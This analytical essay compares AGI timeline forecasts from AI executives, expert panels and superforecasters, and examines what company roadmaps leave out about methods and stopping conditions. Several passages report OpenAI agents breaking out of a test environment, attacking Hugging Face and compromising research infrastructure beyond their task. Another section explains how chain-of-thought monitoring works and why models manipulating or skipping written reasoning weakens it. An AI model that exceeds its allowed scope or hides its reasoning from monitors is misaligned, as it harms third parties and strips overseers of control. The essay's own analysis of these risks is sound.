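The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much detail this takes. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked when AGI would exist, meaning a commercially available system that:

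- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor

In the question put to the panel, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it has. They estimated the probability that this would happen before 2100 and then, assuming it would, the year. The question is far more precise than anything the companies have offered, though it relies on majority opinion rather than a measurement, and a footnote in the write-up gives a different definition based on "top human performance".

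| Statement | Event | Probability | Conditions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's question, 2026 | Two numerical thresholds | 80% before 2100 (median expert) | The year assumes AGI arrives before 2100 | Majority of the panel |
| OpenAI, June 2026: March 2028 | "A significant fraction" of its research | "May" | None given with the date | None named |
| Hassabis, October 2026: two to three years | Every human cognitive ability | None | None reported | None named |
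| Amodei, January 2025: 2026 or 2027 | Better than almost all people at almost everything | None | None reported | None named |
| Musk, October 2025: Grok 5 | Anything a person with a computer can do | 10% | Release of Grok 5 | None named |

Musk is the only executive in the table who gave a probability, but he tied it to a model instead of a date, so any delay to Grok 5 also delays the test. A single 10% forecast is also almost impossible to refute, because it implies that Grok 5 probably won't be AGI. Judging his odds would require many such forecasts and a count of how many came true. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of forecasts whose outcomes are known among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND.

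Hassabis's event is less clear than it looks, because people describe his Einstein test in two ways, and a system could pass one version and fail the other. In Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, a system trained on the knowledge of 1911 has to derive general relativity. In 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), the cutoff is 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, on subjects including special relativity and the random motion of small particles.

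A precise definition can still be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so anyone judging the prediction would have to guess what the company would do.

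### OpenAI's March 2028 target

OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is the most specific date any of these companies has published. OpenAI has kept the date since October 2025 but changed its description of what should happen by then.

Pachocki said on a livestream that he wanted a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI aimed for "a true automated AI researcher" and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to mean a system that handles entire research projects.

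Altman called the target an internal goal, while The Information called it a "very specific prediction". The difference matters because a company can sensibly set a goal it expects to miss. Altman acknowledged that the company might fail, but he didn't say whether he thought the chance of failure was 20% or 80%.

In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki said they believed AI "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, "in tandem with" its staff. In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward an automated researcher that could work "under human supervision", but didn't say how much supervision. Kahn understood the target as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

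These wordings would give different verdicts on the same events.

| Possible situation in March 2028 | October 2025 wording | June 2026 wording | September 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do 60% of the research work, but people plan every project | Missed | Met | Unclear |
| A system can run whole projects alone, but is so expensive that it does 2% of the research | Met | Missed | Probably met, if people can supervise it |
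| A system runs most projects from start to finish, and people review the results | Met | Met | Met |

If running time counts as a measure of research done, OpenAI had met the June target by August 2026. Its agents were then running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or 76% of the combined total (3.1 divided by 4.1). The June wording doesn't exclude this measure, though hardly anyone would accept it.

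The June target is weaker than the October one because it doesn't require a system that can work alone. OpenAI may have become less confident, or it may have changed its goal, since Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be dangerous. OpenAI gave no probability for either target, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

In its September announcement, OpenAI said it would slow or stop development if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. It had recently paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. If a longer pause caused OpenAI to miss March 2028, the miss would be weak evidence about whether the technical forecast had been right. OpenAI hasn't explained how it would adjust the date in that case.

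OpenAI's handling of the intern goal suggests how it might judge the larger one. It declared the goal met "according to our measurements". In his original post, Altman described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of chips, a detail missing from the September definition. That definition covers tasks of a few days, but in the announcement's text OpenAI gives figures for how often people had to step in only on tasks of four to eight hours. eWeek describes the result as agents taking on bounded pieces of work while people decide what needs doing. That fairly describes an intern, so OpenAI's claim is plausible, though outsiders can't check it.

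OpenAI could still make the 2028 date testable by publishing a sample of research projects, the share a system must complete and how much help it may have, then asking an outside group such as METR to judge the results.

### How four executives have moved their dates

Hassabis has brought his forecast forward quickly. The table combines dates from 24matins, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) and Kanchwala.

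| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, possibly earlier | By about 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Roughly 2028–2032 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

In ten months, the late end of Demis Hassabis's range moved forward by six years and the early end by two. The exact path is uncertain because, as Kanchwala notes, news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. His forecasts haven't always moved in this direction. In May 2023 he thought human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*).

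It isn't clear what changed Hassabis's mind in October. 24matins credits progress in AI agents. 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May and plans its first human trials. That funding reflects investors' confidence in the company, which isn't evidence that a model has learned to remember or plan better. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, treats the technical reason as an open question.

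24matins reports that Hassabis has also acknowledged speaking more urgently to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously. That is a legitimate aim, since a 20% chance of AGI by 2029 would justify a lot of preparation. But it makes his dates harder to interpret, because listeners can't tell whether he is giving his best guess or a date he thinks people should be ready for.

Amodei's dates have moved later. According to a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away, which meant 2025 or 2026. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A year later, he wrote that powerful AI could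 be as little as one to two years away, which meant 2027 to 2028. His earliest date slipped by about two years in roughly two and a half years. The comparison is rough, because his wording varied and "as little as" gives only the early end of a range.

Anthropic's official window of late 2026 or early 2027 has now opened. The company's best model matches professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That is remarkable progress, but well short of Amodei's definition, which requires a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners and works alone for weeks. Meeting it within a few months would take a very large jump.

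Altman has kept his main date but changed what he predicts will happen by then. He has also been too cautious at least once. In October 2025, he said OpenAI's systems might make small discoveries in 2026 and big ones in 2028. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. In October 2025, about two months before that deadline, he gave his company's next model only a 10% chance of reaching AGI. He had evidently become less confident, at least about his own company.

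### Dates that have fallen due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. That was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold standard that year with 35 points out of 42.

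Executives made three of the four missed forecasts, all with 2025 deadlines. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years.

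This record is poor, but it probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and it counts one that comes true six months late as a complete miss. It also marked Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That rise refutes his advice about training, but not his forecast that machines would read scans better than people, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if the forecast were true.

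Altman's forecast about agents is also hard to judge. Companies were already using some agents in 2025, so whether it came true depends on how much work an agent has to do before it has "joined the workforce". Musk's miss is the clearest of the four, because people would have noticed a system smarter than any human, and nobody had one at the end of 2025.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI had progressed faster than most groups expected, despite executives' missed deadlines. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

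Todd, who writes about AI and careers, included his own forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most people's.

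Forecasters were even further off about mathematical research. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers produced a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast pace, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. Overall, though, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

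Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it can be expected in six to 18. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target 29 months ahead, so tripling the wait would give January 2033. Hassabis's two to three years would become October 2028 to October 2035. These ranges are a rough guide, because Todd based his rule on short forecasts and there is little reason to assume that errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast over several years.

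He judges company leaders less harshly than AI Forecast Ledger does, partly because he considers how late a predicted event is, while the site records only a hit or a miss. For someone deciding whether to prepare for a change, an event that arrives a year late is very different from one that never arrives.

### What experts, the public and Anthropic's staff expect

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without that assumption. An expert who held all the median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and that chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s.

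The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives this century. Even the early end is a decade after Hassabis's latest date. Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Hassabis's standard is also demanding. The institute's question covers every non-physical occupation, while his standard requires every human cognitive ability.

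The panel's short-term forecasts are a reason to doubt its long-term ones. The institute asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, the median expert expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, while Todd thinks the horizon is on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026.

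These results suggest that 2050 is too late but don't show by how much. A panel can predict dates that are too late for software tasks and still be right that some other ability will take decades. Small changes in a survey's wording can also shift the median date for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and US adults what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030. Of the staff, 91% expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers did.

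*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that it questioned 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers put the answers into an economic model, which gave a median US growth rate for 2030 of 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

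The staff see new models early and use them heavily, so they may know something the public doesn't. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and programming is among the easiest work for AI to speed up. Researchers will have trouble scoring the Nobel question even in 2030, because Nobel committees often wait decades to see which discoveries mattered.

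### Why benchmarks came early and AGI didn't

Superforecasters and academics underestimated progress on benchmarks, while executives gave most of the AGI dates that passed unmet. Executives have reasons to name early dates, such as attracting investors and staff, while superforecasters learn to distrust claims of sudden change. But part of the difference comes from what each group was predicting.

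Benchmark scores can rise much faster than a straight line suggests. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects another two points each year will predict 10% three years later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate this when he made his early forecasts. The faster progress that began in 2024 continued, but he had been unsure it would, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

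Under most definitions, AGI arrives only when the last of the necessary abilities does. If ten such abilities were each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others, the first would arrive after about 11 months on average and the last after more than nine years. Someone who watched only the first few would think progress was astonishing. Mathematics and programming have been among the early arrivals, and many of the best-known benchmarks test them.

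Some missed dates also depended on what people did with the technology. Altman's forecast about the workforce needed employers to adopt agents, and Amodei's forecast about code needed programmers to change how they worked. The expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite shows how much this can matter. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but its median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

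## What do the roadmaps leave unsaid about methods?

A date for AGI is easier to judge when it comes with an explanation of how the work will get done. Outsiders can look for that explanation in six of the documents about AGI: OpenAI's June 2026 plan, Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, Alibaba's 2025 speech on superintelligence, LeCun's blueprint and the Alberta Plan.

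### Six documents compared

In the table, "stated" means another research team could act on what the authors wrote. "Partial" means they named a direction or admitted a problem but left out the specifics. "Architecture" means the system's design, including its modules and how they connect.

| | OpenAI's plan | DeepMind's framework | Amodei's essay | Alibaba's speech | LeCun's blueprint | Alberta Plan |
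|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2028, for research | None | Perhaps one to two years | None for the goal | "Many years" | Five to ten years, for the plan |
| Architecture | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Stated | Stated |
| Training method | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Stated | Stated |
| Data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Stated | Stated |
| Computing power | Absent | Absent | Partial | Stated | Absent | Partial |
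| Test that would show a gap closed | Absent | Stated | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| What happens if the method fails | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Safety conditions for going on | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Who decides | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Only 8 of the 48 marks are "stated", and six of those belong to LeCun and the Alberta researchers. Altman and Pachocki have none. They come closest to a method when they write that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to "test ideas, find mistakes, explore alternatives, and iterate alongside us". This describes what an automated researcher would do, but not how OpenAI would build one.

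In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to be "likely similar to today's LLMs [large language models] in form", but adds that it might have a different architecture, consist of several interacting models or need different training. This description leaves room for nearly every approach anyone is trying.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a speech transcribed in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). He described three stages in which AI learns from people, then assists them, then surpasses them by improving itself. He placed the industry in the second stage and said the third would need, among other things, raw data from the physical world. For example, a car company plans its next model from customer surveys, and he thinks AI with direct access to all the data from the cars could design a far better one.

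The other ingredient was self-learning. "Every interaction will act as fine-tuning," Wu said, meaning that a model's weights would change as people used it. He didn't explain how to stop these updates from erasing old skills, a problem researchers haven't solved. He was much more specific about electricity. Alibaba expects its data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26% more each year. But Wu didn't say what abilities a given amount of computing power would produce.

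LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes each module of his design and lists what he doesn't know how to do. One gap is how the system would learn to break a complex task into subgoals, which he leaves "open for future investigation". If the cost of a plan changes too abruptly for the system to improve the plan by small adjustments, he suggests it could use other kinds of search. He acknowledged the limits of his account in ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, saying "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets."

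*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* has twelve steps, which run from simple learning problems to complete prototypes. For some steps, it names test problems but no pass marks. Sutton and his co-authors call all research plans "suspect and provisional" and explain why theirs can't be complete. Building a whole system requires algorithms for its core abilities, but researchers can't know which abilities it needs until they have built one. They therefore work on the parts and the whole at once and accept that some effort will be wasted.

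A plan with this much detail lets outsiders follow the work even without a firm date. Oak is step 11 of the Alberta Plan, and Sutton said in July 2026 that nobody could build it yet. LeCun's first open question was whether a stack of JEPAs could learn from video, and recent JEPA models still plan only a short way ahead. Outsiders can see that the work is unfinished in both cases, but it is much harder to tell how far OpenAI has come toward "a significant fraction" of its research.

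### Dates without methods, methods without dates

The table suggests the hypothesis that authors give either dates or a description of their method, but not both. OpenAI's plan and Amodei's essay give near dates but have no "stated" marks in the table. LeCun describes a method but gives no date, writing only that working out the obstacles will "probably take many years".

The Alberta Plan is a partial exception. It describes itself in 2022 as "a plan for the next 5–10 years", a period that ends between 2027 and 2032. The plan doesn't promise results by then, but a reader could reasonably ask in 2032 what came of it. When Sutton joined John Carmack's company in 2023, Taproot Edmonton reported the news under the title *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*. So a researcher with a detailed method may also have a year attached to his work when he enters a business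 partnership.

DeepMind's framework and Alibaba's speech contain neither a date for the goal nor a full method, so they are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. The hypothesis roughly describes the other four documents, but it describes the companies behind them less well, because companies disclose different things in different places. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to reach its 2028 target, but the June plan leaves this out.

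The pattern probably exists because people reason differently about dates and methods. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that *if* exponential progress continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Anyone can make a forecast like this by extending a curve, without knowing what will keep it rising. A researcher who starts from a list of unsolved steps has more trouble setting a date. Twelve consecutive steps that each took between six months and three years would take between 6 and 36 years in total.

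### Why the methods are missing

Trade secrecy is the simplest explanation, since a company that has found a better way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to keep reporting on its progress toward self-improvement while balancing "the need to protect security and proprietary information".

This could explain why OpenAI's plan leaves out the architecture, training method and data. It doesn't explain the rest of the column well, because a competitor would gain almost nothing from learning which test OpenAI will apply in March 2028, or what OpenAI will do if the automated researcher doesn't work. Companies also let some researchers publish their ideas. LeCun was at Meta when he released his blueprint, and the title page of the Alberta Plan lists DeepMind's Alberta office.

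Another possibility is that the companies don't know the method. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's "large-scale training runs are experiments" with results that sometimes surprise it. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment using an enormous amount of computing power, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. If that is right, a detailed design for a 2028 system would be partly guesswork.

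Companies can reasonably decline to promise a design while they are uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out the open questions and the fallback plan. LeCun and Sutton were at least as uncertain, and they wrote theirs down.

Pachocki's essay also shows that OpenAI can say more about its methods when it wants to. He writes that since about 2017 the company has concentrated on a few research directions that improve with more computing power, and that he sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. This is only an outline, but it gives more detail about method than the whole June plan, which he co-wrote three months earlier.

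The two documents differ mostly in their audience. The June plan, which opens with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, is written for general readers, who don't need to know about training runs. Fletcher and Khan (2026) take a harsher view in *Pathways to AGI*, calling AI companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that legitimize existing business models and influence when partners, regulators or investors demand proof. The plans built on those definitions could serve the same purposes, though there is little evidence that they are deliberately vague.

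ChinaTalk (2025) describes Wu's speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. His most exact figures are about cloud infrastructure, which Alibaba sells.

The June plan and the speech probably leave out details about methods because they were written for the public, though secrecy would have limited what either company published anyway. But a company writing for the public can still add a technical appendix with a test, a budget and a list of open questions. OpenAI added an appendix on its methods to its September report about agents.

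### Measures that leave the method open

Burnell and colleagues deliberately left method out of DeepMind's framework. They assess what a system can do and "do not prescribe any specific modeling approaches". They apply this even to memory. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because of how the human brain works, but a machine may have no such division, so the framework measures only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

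The history of these gaps supports this approach. Developers narrowed many of them mainly by training larger models rather than by building in the ingredients that Lake and colleagues recommended, so a test that gave points for those ingredients would have missed much of the progress.

Neutrality also means, however, that outsiders can't tell from a score whether the goal is near. Suppose two companies each have a system that beats the median person on eight of the ten faculties. One company's training method has steadily raised the remaining two scores for a year, while the other company has tried everything it knows without raising them. The two systems' profiles could be identical today, although the first company may be months from the goal and the second may need an idea that nobody has had.

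Publishing the profiles every few months would help, because one company's weak scores would rise while the other's stayed flat. But a flat score can jump when a company changes its method, and a rising score can stall when the method runs out of data or computing power. Someone who knows the method can at least look for signs of either change in advance.

Burnell and colleagues are right about how to build a test, so the test doesn't have to change. But the critics are right that a roadmap needs more, and Google DeepMind could publish a model's profile together with what it plans to try on the weakest faculties and what it would conclude if those attempts failed.

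### What Pachocki's essay says about slowing down

Method matters for safety as well as for forecasting, because a company that doesn't know where its method will lead needs to know when to abandon it. OpenAI conceded in September that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with systems that still do what people intend. Its goal for March 2028, an automated researcher under human supervision, is a step toward such self-improvement.

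Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the same day. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He considers value alignment the more important problem in the long run. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for instance, they followed a rule against manipulating people but didn't generalize from it, and they went beyond their task in other ways that the rule's purpose should have excluded.

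Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, OpenAI relies heavily on checking them. Its main method is chain-of-thought monitoring:

1. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts.
2. During training, OpenAI rewards the result and leaves the reasoning unscored, so the model gains nothing directly by hiding bad intentions there.
3. People or other AI systems read the reasoning and look for signs of misbehavior.

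Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none" is consistent with models needing less written reasoning.

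Because of these problems, OpenAI's chief scientist warns that labs can't responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But he gives no figure for how reliable monitoring must be, and "much longer" could mean three months or three years. OpenAI could make the condition testable by planting known misbehavior in its models' work, publishing the share that its monitors catch, and naming the share below which it would stop scaling.

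Kahn finds a circular argument in the essay. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is to build defenses against dangerous AI, so his answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki does warn against making defense "an excuse for recklessness". His position is coherent if a company builds defenses with the models it can already control and delays the ones it can't. That again requires a threshold, because without one a company could always cite the need for defense as a reason to continue.

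### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 gives a better idea of what its promise to slow or stop unsafe development means in practice.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

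On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for severe risks. The company then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

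The total therefore fell by only roughly 2%. If Astra-class work had been using 100 units of computing power, it lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must already have been using about 293 units. The total then fell from 393 units to 384.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these figures, which weaken its case that it had slowed down. They show that restricting one model can leave the overall pace of research almost unchanged. OpenAI suggests that debates about pacing should cover what happens to computing power when new controls apply. For a stopping condition to be useful, a company would have to specify whether it applies to a single model, a type of training or the company's total use of chips.

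The threshold also didn't keep OpenAI from releasing Astra, which it launched less than a month later. Kahn reports that Astra was the first model the company had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

### Who would decide

In June, Altman and Pachocki left slowing down to a future international organization. By September, Pachocki was promising that OpenAI would act alone if necessary, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wants governments to turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race can safely go.

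Anthropic has put more emphasis on coordination among labs. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thinks all leading labs, including Anthropic, should be ready to slow down together once models start to build the next generation. A coordinated slowdown would do more than one company's pause because rivals couldn't use the time to catch up. But any company can block it by refusing to join, so Pachocki's promise to act alone is stronger in that respect.

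Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, but applying it still takes judgment. METR's range of estimates for October includes values above and below that threshold, and someone also had to judge how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

OpenAI currently judges whether it has met its own goals. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set its research-intern goal, defined it, measured it and published the grade. Self-assessment is more worrying for a safety condition. A company that claims too early to have met a research goal misleads people about its progress, but deciding too early that its models are safe may also put outsiders at risk. Pachocki's auditors could reduce this problem if someone first tells them what standard to apply.
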